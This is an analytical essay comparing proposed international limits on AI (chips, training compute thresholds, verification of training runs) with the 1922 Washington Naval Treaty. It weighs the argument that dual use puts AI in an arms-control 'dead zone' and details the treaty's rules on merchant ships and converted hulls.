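# Whether dual use makes AI arms control unlike the limitation of warships

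## Naval limits, dual-use technology and the question about AI

Arms control is when states agree to restrict the weapons they build, keep or use. In one of the best-known examples, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed on how many tons of battleships each could own. The treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936.

States now face the practical question of whether they could do anything similar with artificial intelligence. AI was among the topics when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). On 29 September, AI laboratories signed an accord with the White House on safety controls and outside audits. The accord is not legally binding, according to Mahmood (2026) in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, and some in Washington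 now want a similar one with China.

A common reply is that the naval precedent does not apply to AI, because the same chips, models and methods serve civilian and military ends. According to *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the Washington think tank R Street, "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states could count and cap. They may be right, but ships also have civilian uses, and "AI" refers to several quite different things, so the argument needs to be more specific before anyone can test it.

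### What the 1922 treaty limited

The treaty's main provision was a ceiling on capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displace more than 10,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. In practice, these were battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives each power a total for these ships and a smaller one for carriers.

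| Power | Capital ships (total tons) | Aircraft carriers (total tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The 1922 treaty also limited individual ships. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. The treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but each ship could be no larger than 10,000 tons. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added rules for these smaller vessels.

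The treaty listed by name the capital ships each power could keep, and its tonnage totals applied as new ships replaced old ones. Britain kept 22 ships totalling 580,450 tons, which was above its eventual ceiling, and the United States kept 18 totalling 500,650 tons, which was a little below its own. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of their other capital ships. With a few listed exceptions, no power could start a new capital ship for ten years from November 1921. A power that built a replacement had to tell the others the date it laid the keel and the ship's planned displacement, length, beam and draft.

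In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how 24 military technologies have fared in arms control, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that the naval treaties had no arrangements for joint monitoring. Each government relied on its own intelligence services to watch the others' shipyards.

The naval limits used tonnage because nobody could directly measure what the admirals cared about, the ability to win a battle at sea. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with an address that appears in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). His naval experts had advised him that capital-ship tonnage "may fairly be taken to measure the relative strength of navies". The reasoning was that smaller fighting ships ought to be in sensible proportion to capital ships, so a limit on capital ships could be used to set limits for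 the whole fleet. Hughes also proposed to start from each navy's existing strength. The American, British and Japanese totals stand in the proportion 5:5:3.

The negotiators then had to agree on how to measure tonnage. They chose standard displacement, the weight of a complete ship, manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or spare boiler water. They also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds. Without a common measure, a government could have gained thousands of tons by changing its method of calculation.

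Tonnage was still a rough measure. Two ships of equal weight can differ a good deal in fighting power, so the drafters also limited guns. They restricted the rebuilding of existing ships too. An owner could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but with narrow exceptions could not change the side armour or the main guns. R Street's objection that a count of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) tracks its capability badly is fair, but the naval powers managed with an imperfect proxy. They needed one that rivals could estimate from outside and that an owner could not easily get around.

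The treaty ran until 31 December 1936 and would have continued after that if no power had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. According to Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, the preceding talks had centred on whether disarmament should rest on equality of armament or equality of security, which was a dispute about the ratio. Hull, then Secretary of State, did not mention merchant ships or any difficulty in telling them from warships. The end of the treaty is therefore poor evidence that dual use defeats arms control. R Street draws a different warning from it, that a partner may leave and build freely while the others have planned their navies around the limits. That is a real worry, but it applies equally to weapons with no civilian use.

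### Dual use and general-purpose technology

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. Almost every technology fits this definition. Vaynman and Volpe argue that every modern arms control agreement, including those on naval vessels, limits a military asset with some civilian use. If they are right, dual use alone does not rule out an agreement.

Technologies differ in the kind and degree of overlap between their military and civilian uses, which Vaynman and Volpe describe with two terms. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version or use of a technology from the civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

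A general-purpose technology is one that much of the economy uses, such as electricity or computing. The category is narrower than dual use, and economists identify it by wide spread and costs that fall over time. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, put AI in this class and compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Nuclear technology is dual use but not general-purpose. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but the technology has only a few civilian or military uses. States have accepted inspectors in their nuclear plants. Showing that AI is dual use therefore does not show that it is general-purpose, and even if AI as a whole is general-purpose, some parts of it may not be.

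The powers of 1922 limited warships, but not the shipbuilding and steelmaking industries or the steam turbine. Lamberth and Scharre similarly observe that states in the decades around 1900 tried to regulate submarines, aircraft and poison gas, but could not sensibly have agreed on "No industrialization". AI is a whole field of technology, so the fair comparison is between a battleship and some equally definite part of AI.

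### The parts of AI that a limit could touch

Modern AI models come out of a chain of production, and a rule could take hold at several places along it.

Developers train the leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which run for weeks at a time. Chips are physical goods that somebody has to make, sell and deliver, so a government can in principle count them. Proposals often give amounts of computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip.

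Developers install the chips in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy supplies of electricity. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes data centres and their power sources as visible infrastructure, and says an agreement could require operators to produce logs of what the machines had done. The logs matter because observers cannot tell what the machines are doing by looking at the building.

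That work may be a training run, the computation that produces a model from data. Its size, or training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pre-training builds most of a model's general abilities. Post-training then adjusts the model, for instance to follow instructions or to do better at a particular task. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on such thresholds. According to the *Summary* of the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it would require monitoring for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, ban post-training above 10<sup>23</sup>, and ban all training above 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban on all training is the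 closest equivalent in current proposals to the rule that no battleship may exceed 35,000 tons.

However, a threshold can trigger disclosure without setting a limit. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would have to declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could still carry them out. Each side would have warning of the other's runs, but neither would be restricted. Under the naval treaty, the powers had to report new ships and also keep within the agreed totals.

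A training run produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Battleships were much harder to duplicate, because a government whose spies stole a ship's plans still needed a shipyard and years of work to build its own.

The last stage is deployed use, meaning what people do with a finished model. Running a trained model, called inference, generally takes far less computing than training it. The same model might summarise contracts for a law firm and sort intelligence reports for an army. A limit at this stage would restrict conduct, for example by banning the use of AI for a particular task, rather than possession.

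The parts of AI development do not all carry the same danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large pre-training runs, partly because a restriction on them can be stated and checked. But it also says that substantial danger is likely to come from post-training and from inference on existing models. In 1922 the naval powers counted the ships that did the fighting, whereas the parts of AI that are easiest to count are several steps away from the harm. I think this difference is too easily overlooked and deserves some weight.

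*Correction: the garbled sentence in the paragraph above should read, "One difference from 1922 deserves some weight: the thing that the naval powers counted was also the thing that did the fighting."*

### Three questions for each case

Observers could tell battleships from civilian ships by their large guns, heavy armour and advanced propulsion, and by a building process quite unlike the mass production of cargo ships, according to Vaynman and Volpe. A battleship could be disguised, but this took substantial alterations and made it worse at its job. Whether a limited item can be told from its civilian counterpart can also depend on who is looking and from where. Two data centres may look identical in a satellite photograph and still differ in ways that an inspector with access to the logs could establish.

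Arms control also depends on how quickly and how well an owner can convert a civilian object into a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe treat the speed of conversion as part of distinguishability, but it deserves separate treatment here because an object that is clearly civilian today can be a weapon next month. Rivals have time to notice and respond if conversion takes two years in a shipyard, but they may not if it takes an afternoon. Software is the extreme case, and Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state could simply update a system after the inspectors had left. Quality and cost also matter, since a quick conversion that produces a weak weapon may not be worth forbidding. The 1922 naval treaty addressed conversion with rules for merchant ships and unfinished hulls.

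Limiting battleships gave up very little civilian value, and it did not reduce commercial shipping. Hughes offered to scrap 15 American capital ships then under construction, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. That was a serious sacrifice of military spending, but Harding and Hughes both presented an end to the building race as relief for indebted economies.

The losses from limiting AI depend heavily on where the limit is set. A tight cap on all advanced chips would affect hospitals, banks and universities. A cap on the largest training runs would directly restrict only the few developers able to afford them, but everyone else would lose whatever the untrained models might have done. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to keep current applications available, so the main loss would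 be future ones. Better inspection cannot remove that loss, so a government could be certain that its rival was complying and still conclude that keeping the limit meant giving up too much.

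## The argument that AI is too general to limit

In 1922 the five naval powers agreed to limit warships even though merchant ships carried the world's trade. Anyone who thinks AI is different therefore needs a reason other than its wide civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe make the most careful attempt to give one. They argue that a technology is hard to limit through arms control when both outsiders cannot tell its military uses from its civilian ones and any inspection close enough to tell them apart would reveal too much about everything else the technology does.

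### Why inspection can cost more than it is worth

The reasoning starts from a trade-off that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare. A state that accepts a limit wants to check that its rival is complying, but the access this requires also exposes weak points that a hostile state could exploit in an arms race or a war. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they will not reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one. Daley applies this to AI. A monitor who checked the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres do national-security work.

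Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off worse. How much a state needs to see depends on distinguishability, which they break into four attributes. The most obvious is physical properties. A warship has a distinctive size and shape, whereas some biological agents are microscopic. The second is the development pathway, the route from design to finished product. If the same equipment makes the military and civilian versions, a government can work towards the weapon while claiming to want only the civilian product. The third is deployment, which covers where and how the owners use the technology. By the 1970s the superpowers kept nuclear missiles in hardened underground silos and launched civilian rockets from well-known pads above ground, so observers could tell them apart. The fourth is speed of conversion.

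How much an inspection gives away depends on integration, which Vaynman and Volpe assess by two attributes borrowed from economists' work on general-purpose technologies. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses. Marginal cost is the cost of building and fielding one more unit, which matters because cheap technologies spread. They score the armed forces and the civilian economy separately, since the two can differ. Armies use artillery everywhere, for example, but civilians use it for little besides avalanche control. They call a technology with few uses "niche".

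Their example of the damage from inspection is a treaty on armed drones. To check that a civilian factory was not secretly making them, inspectors would have to go inside, where they might learn how the country builds its unarmed military drones, which factories to bomb or sabotage in a war, and how a commercial rival designs its power systems. Nuclear inspectors pose less of a threat because a nuclear plant has little to do with the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets for the Soviet Union, but they raised no wider military objection. They even saw an advantage in inspection, because it would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

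### The record of 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology they could identify as a weapon or a platform for weapons in the modern era, 24 in all. Some changed character over time, so they divided the history into 29 episodes and scored each as high or low on both dimensions.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with little trouble over dual use |
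| Distinguishable and highly integrated | 16 | Naval vessels, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, relying on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Indistinguishable and niche | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, rockets before 1970 | Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
| Indistinguishable and highly integrated | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones from 2006, space technology from 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system |

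They call the combination in the bottom row the "dead zone". States there need close inspection and cannot afford it.

The most persuasive evidence comes from cases where the technology itself changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles and its space programme, so American negotiators asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Space launchers had grown larger and still used liquid fuel, while the missiles had gone into silos. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limits in the SALT I and SALT II talks. Other scholars credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the change to differences in the rockets.

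Space technology, by contrast, became harder to limit as spacecraft grew more versatile. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification, because American officials trusted their own intelligence to spot a violation. Later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in 1987–89. A Reagan administration report of 1984 gave both reasons the theory predicts: systems built for other missions could attack satellites, and inspections would disclose too much.

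Relations between the superpowers also worsened over this period, which could explain the failures without dual use. But worsening relations are unlikely to fully explain why the two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress.

Warships belong to the largest group. In Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, naval vessels score high on integration in both the military and the civilian columns, since ships carry freight, catch fish and move passengers as well as fight. They stay out of the dead zone because they are usually easy to tell apart from civilian ships. Besides having guns, armour and special construction, warships in many countries fly different flags from merchant ships, and they often appear in separate registers. Some were disguised, such as the Q-ships of the two world wars, armed vessels that posed as merchant ships to lure submarines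 to the surface. AI also scores high on integration, so in this theory it differs from battleships only in whether an outsider can tell what it is for.

### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe place military AI in the dead zone. They argue that it will look like civilian AI because the differences lie inside the software, where an inspector could find them only with access to its inner workings. But the same methods will be used in a country's weapons and its commercial products, so a state that opened one system to inspectors might expose many others. They expect this problem to remain even after governments learn what military AI is good for, which makes their argument stronger than the common one that AI is too new to regulate.

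They advise states to regulate behaviour rather than possession. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development. Lamberth and Scharre suggest, for example, rules for how an uncrewed naval vessel should act near other ships and signal that it is about to use force. Other navies could monitor compliance without reading any code. But a software update could change the vessel's behaviour overnight, and outsiders could not see how a state used AI in nuclear command. Vaynman and Volpe concede that states would also learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

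R Street was equally pessimistic in May 2026, a week before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. It recommended talks and crisis channels but no binding terms, because a research programme that complied with an AI treaty would look just like one that broke it. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes ever, while other parties complied. The example fits the theory well, since Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the same group as AI. But R Street is wrong that the naval treaty failed for the same reason, because Japan left openly and better verification would not have kept it in.

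R Street also claims that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, and there is a stronger argument for this than the complaint about counting parameters. A treaty needs a unit whose meaning stays the same. Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around "breakout time", the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI, because the link between training compute and performance is poorly understood.

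A cap on training compute would also need regular revision to keep the same models out of reach, because the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time, whereas the drafters of 1922 could write a fixed limit of 35,000 tons into their treaty. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, the requirement would fall about ten-thousandfold over ten years, the length of the naval building holiday. Image recognition is only one task, and others may improve at a different pace.

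Lamberth and Scharre also explain why "AI" is a poor subject for a treaty. It is an enabling technology, which improves other things and is seldom a weapon by itself. Its definition is vague, so a rule of "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas". It is also likely to be widely available, so an agreement would need many signatories. A guided weapon with a clever algorithm may look identical to one without.

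Lamberth and Scharre draw a milder conclusion than Vaynman and Volpe do. The industrial-age rules on submarines and aircraft broke down because of how those weapons worked in war, not because they were hard to define. Where the worrying feature is invisible, Lamberth and Scharre propose limiting a visible one. States that feared swarms of intelligent small drones could ban all armed small drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Armies would lose some harmless drones under such a ban, but an observer could check compliance.

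### The cost of giving up civilian uses

A separate objection is that a limit on AI could take away commercial products and public services that people use, along with tax revenue. The 1922 naval treaty, by contrast, saved governments money. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer study by Lamberth and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), identifies avoiding an expensive naval race as a primary motive for the treaty. Scrapping half-built battleships saved the cost of completing and running them. Finance ministers, who had good reason to support the treaty in 1922, might well oppose a limit on AI today.

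Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists this overlap of economic and military value as one of eight ways in which AI is harder to govern than the weapons that states have successfully controlled. The paper is weak support because it is a preliminary working paper by a single author, who chose the eight headings, and it compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, not with warships. Vaynman and Volpe give the argument better support in a remark in their appendix, where they observe that competition in technologies such as engines and semiconductors can leave both sides better off, so states have little reason to want a limit. If AI is like that, states lack a motive to limit it, and no inspection system will give them one.

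Trade figures suggest that a limit on only the most advanced hardware can leave most of the chip trade unaffected. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that China imported more than $400 billion of chips a year, and that American export controls on the most advanced ones affected only about 1 percent of the Chinese chip market. That share is based on chip sales, however, and is a poor guide to the value of what people would have done with the missing chips. It should also grow each year if the limit stays fixed, as Lamberth and Scharre note, because today's leading chips will become ordinary ones.

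Military value may matter more than any of this, since CNAS concludes that it has the most influence on whether states want to control a weapon. Governments have been readier to give up chemical weapons than nuclear ones because chemical weapons are less useful, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. If the leading powers refuse to limit AI because they expect it to win wars, dual use is not the reason. Such a refusal would not be inevitable, as the naval powers limited the same ships by which they measured a navy's strength.

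### Whether the theory applies to AI

Vaynman and Volpe's rules would exclude AI from their data set. The data set includes weapons and weapon platforms but leaves out components, technologies that enable or improve weapons, support and logistics, and means of production. The appendix gives sample scores for some of the excluded technologies, and semiconductors, high-performance computers, electricity and internal combustion engines would fall in the dead zone. No treaty limits any of these. Including them would have made the theory look better, but Vaynman and Volpe thought this would be misleading because states had so little reason to restrict them.

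Setting enabling technologies aside as poor evidence was scrupulous, but it undercuts the forecast, which applies the theory to AI, an enabling technology by their own description. States have hardly ever wanted to limit enabling technologies such as engines and electricity, so the history of these technologies cannot show what happens when states badly want to limit one and find that they cannot inspect it.

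The sample scores also depend on whether one rates an underlying technology or the machines built with it. States have limited aircraft and armoured vehicles, which fall outside the dead zone, although the internal combustion engine they depended on falls within it. If someone in 1921 had scored steelmaking or the steam turbine, the naval treaty would have looked hopeless. The forecast likewise treats AI as a single technology, but its parts may score differently. Some may be as hard to inspect as Vaynman and Volpe fear, while Daley, who uses their framework, places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

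Vaynman and Volpe returned to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They still put AI in the dead zone, and they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because its inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data. But they now pay more attention to how AI affects other weapons. Some enabling technologies, such as stealth and the internal combustion engine, made military equipment easier to recognise, while others, such as digital computing, made it harder.

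They expect AI mostly to make military and civilian technology harder to tell apart. Software can turn a civilian drone to military use in hours, whereas earlier conversions took months. Uncrewed weapons may also lack features that once identified them, such as crew compartments. One of their examples is a cargo ship with AI navigation that its owner fits with missile launchers and sends out as a crewless warship. If they are right, AI could in time weaken the distinction that made the naval treaties possible.

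The same chapter also makes the problem look less fixed than it did in 2023. Missiles and space rockets became easy to tell apart because governments made different choices about how to base and fuel them. States could likewise require military AI to run on separate hardware or isolated networks, or to carry a technical watermark. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set such standards, and argue that companies would join for access to government contracts and valuable markets.

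The missile precedent gives this idea little support. Each superpower put its missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and would have done so without arms control. A watermark gives an army no comparable protection. A state that wanted to cheat could leave the mark off, and its military system would pass for a civilian one.

Vaynman and Volpe also hold monitoring methods constant to isolate the effect of the technology being monitored. That is reasonable for a historical study, but much of the current work on AI agreements tries to change those methods. Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to prove how an operator had used them without disclosing the details of the training. Daley calls the aim "filterability", meaning the separation of the proof of compliance from the secrets around it. If it worked, high integration would matter much less. Daley calls it a conjecture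 whether it can work against a hostile state, and warns that better analysis could also expose secrets, because a monitor could store harmless-looking records today and extract secrets from them with later software. Fear of this might lead states to release less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and prompt demands for closer inspection.

The theory also holds politics constant. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would tolerate, and as Daley notes, neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

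Politics also plays a large role in the longer record of arms control. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Missiles did not become harder to recognise in those years, and they attribute the drop to a change in trust between the major powers. They also found that nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight at all, which shows that states often sign without inspectors. This does not make verification unimportant, because some of these treaties, like the naval ones, covered things that each side could watch for itself. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters. They claim only that dual use makes agreement harder, other things being equal, which is a much weaker claim than that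 the obstacles to AI controls are insurmountable.

The evidence for the dead zone is also small, consisting of only five episodes. One of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, although the Soviet violations support the warning about verification. Another, motor vehicles, is included because fighters can mount a machine gun on a pickup truck, but it is hard to see why any government would have wanted a treaty on pickup trucks. The detailed case rests mainly on anti-satellite weapons.

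The entries for conventional weapons have gaps too. The one on fixed-wing aircraft omits the Washington Conference's decision to leave aircraft unlimited, which is awkward because Vaynman and Volpe score aircraft as easy to distinguish. The entry on naval vessels bases its high score on physical features, construction and deployment, and does not discuss speed of conversion, the first danger they raise about AI in 2025. Yet it lists a 1907 Hague convention on converting merchant ships into warships, so governments of the time evidently thought this could happen quickly enough to need rules.

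## Merchant ships and unfinished hulls under the Washington Treaty

Newspapers raised the dual-use objection to naval limits before the Washington Conference opened. In October 1921 the New York Times correspondent in Washington reported that the American government was looking closely at how easily a navy could put guns on merchant ships and commission them for war. According to the cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *Armament Problem* (1921), cutting navies would be futile without also limiting the use of commercial fleets for fighting, and the conference would have to weigh the naval strength each country held in its merchant ships.

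This worry came from the First World War, when Britain armed dozens of passenger liners and used many of them to enforce its blockade of Germany in northern waters. If a liner with guns was as good as a warship, a country with a large merchant fleet could accept a limit on warships and lose very little. The negotiators knew this and agreed to limits anyway, so either they had found a way to deal with convertible ships or such ships mattered less than the newspapers supposed.

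### What the Americans first proposed

The written plan that Hughes presented with his opening address (it follows the address in Harding and Hughes) went further than the eventual treaty, setting total tonnages for almost every class of fighting ship. The United States and Britain would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers, and Japan would have had three-fifths as much of each.

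Paragraph 15 exempted many other vessels, including fuel ships, supply ships, repair ships, tugs, minesweepers and "vessels readily convertible from merchant vessels". The plan gives no reason, but it was probably that a cap on naval supply ships would have achieved little when any government could buy or hire cargo ships to do much the same job within weeks. The plan explicitly applied this reasoning to naval aircraft, which it did not limit because builders could readily adapt commercial types.

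Paragraph 16 was meant to keep the exemption from becoming a loophole. It barred new exempt craft that exceeded 3,000 tons and 15 knots and carried more than four 5-inch guns. A ship limited to 15 knots could not have kept up with a battle fleet. The wording was loose, since the "and" could mean that a ship had to exceed all three limits before the rule applied.

Another clause, paragraph 12(g), barred each navy from making parts for a new capital ship, such as hull sections, engines or guns, before the date when the agreement allowed it to order the ship. Each power would also have given the others a list of the parts. A similar clause covered smaller warships. The danger was that a yard with finished engines and guns in store could build a battleship much faster than one starting from steel plate, and rivals would have had no battleship to see until then.

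The final treaty kept the plan's duty to report new ships but left out its rule on the manufacture of parts. That rule was the closest the plan came to regulating industry instead of ships, and it would have been by far the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot see inside a gun factory. The powers could drop it because a battleship still took years to assemble.

The American plan, printed in The Omaha Bee as *Text of American Proposals For Limitation of Armament* (1921), closed with a paragraph on merchant ships. Its reasoning was that a merchant fleet matters more as navies shrink, so "regulations must be provided to govern its conversion features for war purposes". Ten armed liners add a tenth to a fleet of a hundred cruisers but triple a fleet of five. Dual use therefore becomes a bigger problem as a limit gets tighter, and an agreement that cuts weapons deeply has to give more attention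 to civilian substitutes than one that only stops arsenals from growing.

On 30 December 1921 the committee on naval armaments discussed limiting cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister, accepted the limit but said that the conference should also consider large merchant ships for the limit to be effective. The chairman replied that the matter was very important but could wait. The exchange appears in *Washington Conference*, a press cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive.

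Reporters also expected France to ask for a definition of a merchant ship, to prevent countries from converting large, fast vessels into cruisers when war came. Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum* calls the request only probable, but reports that naval experts were already working on the question. France and Japan had an interest in raising it because their merchant fleets were far smaller than Britain's.

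By 9 January 1922 expectations had changed, and Papers Past's *Naval Holiday* reported that the conference would probably limit the calibre of guns on merchant ships and forbid governments to subsidise companies that built stronger ships able to carry heavy guns. A subsidy ban would have mattered because Britain had lent Cunard the money for its liners *Lusitania* and *Mauretania* on terms that let the Admiralty use them in war.

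The powers adopted neither the subsidy ban nor a definition of a merchant ship. The treaty defines only capital ship, aircraft carrier and standard displacement. Leaving merchant ships undefined was sensible, because any definition based on size or speed would have covered the largest liners, which had good commercial reasons to be large and fast. The drafters instead wrote rules about what a government could do to a merchant ship in peacetime.

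### Where the treaty drew the line

Article XI of the treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons. The largest liners were well over that size, and navies expected to use them as troopships. The article therefore exempted any ship that was not built specifically for fighting, had not been taken over by a government in peacetime for fighting, and helped the war effort in some way other than fighting.

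These conditions concern a ship's origin, control and use, not its appearance. The same liner could fall outside the limit as a troopship and inside it as an armed cruiser. The treaty's limits therefore depended partly on what a ship was for, even though ships are supposedly the easy case because anyone can recognise a battleship.

Article XIV forbade governments and owners to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for the installation of weapons, except that they could stiffen the decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. A gun of that size recoils hard enough to damage an ordinary deck, so a liner needed this structural work before it could fight. If the work had been done in peacetime, the liner could go to sea as soon as a dockyard had bolted on the guns and gunners had been found. The exception was a substantial concession to countries with many liners, above all Britain.

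The treaty also limited this concession. Liners could be prepared for guns of up to 6 inches, while cruisers could carry 8-inch guns and battleships 16-inch guns. The weight of a shell rises roughly with the cube of the gun's calibre, because a shell that is twice as wide is usually also about twice as long. An 8-inch shell therefore weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one, and a 16-inch shell about 19 times as much.

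Article XIV covered work on the merchant ship itself but did not stop a navy from storing guns ashore or training the crew. TIME's *Army & Navy* (1927) reported that in August 1927 the United States Navy announced a plan to form a body of reserve officers on each merchant ship, trained as a unit and ready to take command of a fighting ship at once. Each officer would receive a twelfth of the salary of his wartime rank, or $250 a year for a future lieutenant commander. The plan shortened the time needed for conversion without altering the ships.

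The article would also have been hard to enforce, because the treaty had no inspectors and a naval attaché on the quayside could not easily judge whether a deck would bear a 6-inch gun or an 8-inch one. The powers could tolerate that uncertainty because a cheat would have gained so little. A liner secretly strengthened for 8-inch guns would still have had no armour, and a single shell could have wrecked its boilers and engines.

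The rules for capital ships on the scrapping list were much stricter. Article XIII banned turning them back into warships. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the owner had to make each surplus ship incapable of fighting by removing or destroying its guns, fire-control instruments, ammunition, torpedoes and wireless sets, and either its conning tower and side armour or its main engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. France and Italy could later keep two old ships each for training, after destroying their conning towers.

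The January press summary listed another option, converting a surplus warship to commercial or harbour use. The final text left it out and so, whatever the drafters' reasons, ruled out such conversions. A battleship hull in civilian service would have been more dangerous than any other merchant ship, because its owner could have kept a size and strength that no liner had.

Article XIV limited how far a navy could prepare merchant ships for conversion, but only in peacetime. Under Article XXII, a power fighting a war that affected its naval defence could suspend most of its treaty obligations after giving notice. Even then, it could not bring back scrapped ships or seize warships that its yards were building for foreign customers. It could, however, arm as many liners as it liked, and the treaty accepted that merchant ships would be converted once fighting began.

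### Warship hulls that became aircraft carriers

The best-known conversions under the treaty were of unfinished warships, not civilian ships. Hughes's plan would have scrapped six unfinished American battlecruisers and three unfinished Japanese ships, the battleship *Kaga* and the battlecruisers *Amagi* and *Akagi*. Article IX allowed each power to save two such hulls by completing them as aircraft carriers. The stated reason was economy, since the money already spent on the hulls would otherwise have been wasted.

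Ordinary carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, but the two conversions could reach 33,000 tons each. If a conversion carried any gun above 6 inches, it could have no more than eight guns in all, not counting anti-aircraft and other light guns, and Article X capped the calibre at 8 inches. The negotiators also raised the American and British carrier allowances from Hughes's original 80,000 tons to 135,000, enough for five ships of 27,000 tons, and Kato obtained an increase to 81,000, enough for three. Two conversions at the full 33,000 tons would use nearly half of the American allowance.

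The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into aircraft carriers, which entered service at the end of 1927. Each displaced about 36,000 tons. The navy justified the excess over the treaty limit with the 3,000-ton allowance for extra protection on existing ships, a generous reading for ships still under construction. Japan chose to convert *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked *Amagi* on the slipway, so Japan converted *Kaga* instead. *Akagi* and *Kaga* later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

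These ships, sometimes cited as proof that the treaty's categories were porous, show that a navy can convert a hull from one military category to another and that an agreement has to cover both categories. They are not evidence about dual use, because the hulls had no civilian purpose before or after the conversion. The work took about five years in full view of the other powers, so nobody had to enter a factory to find out what the owner intended. The treaty counted the finished ships against a tonnage total.

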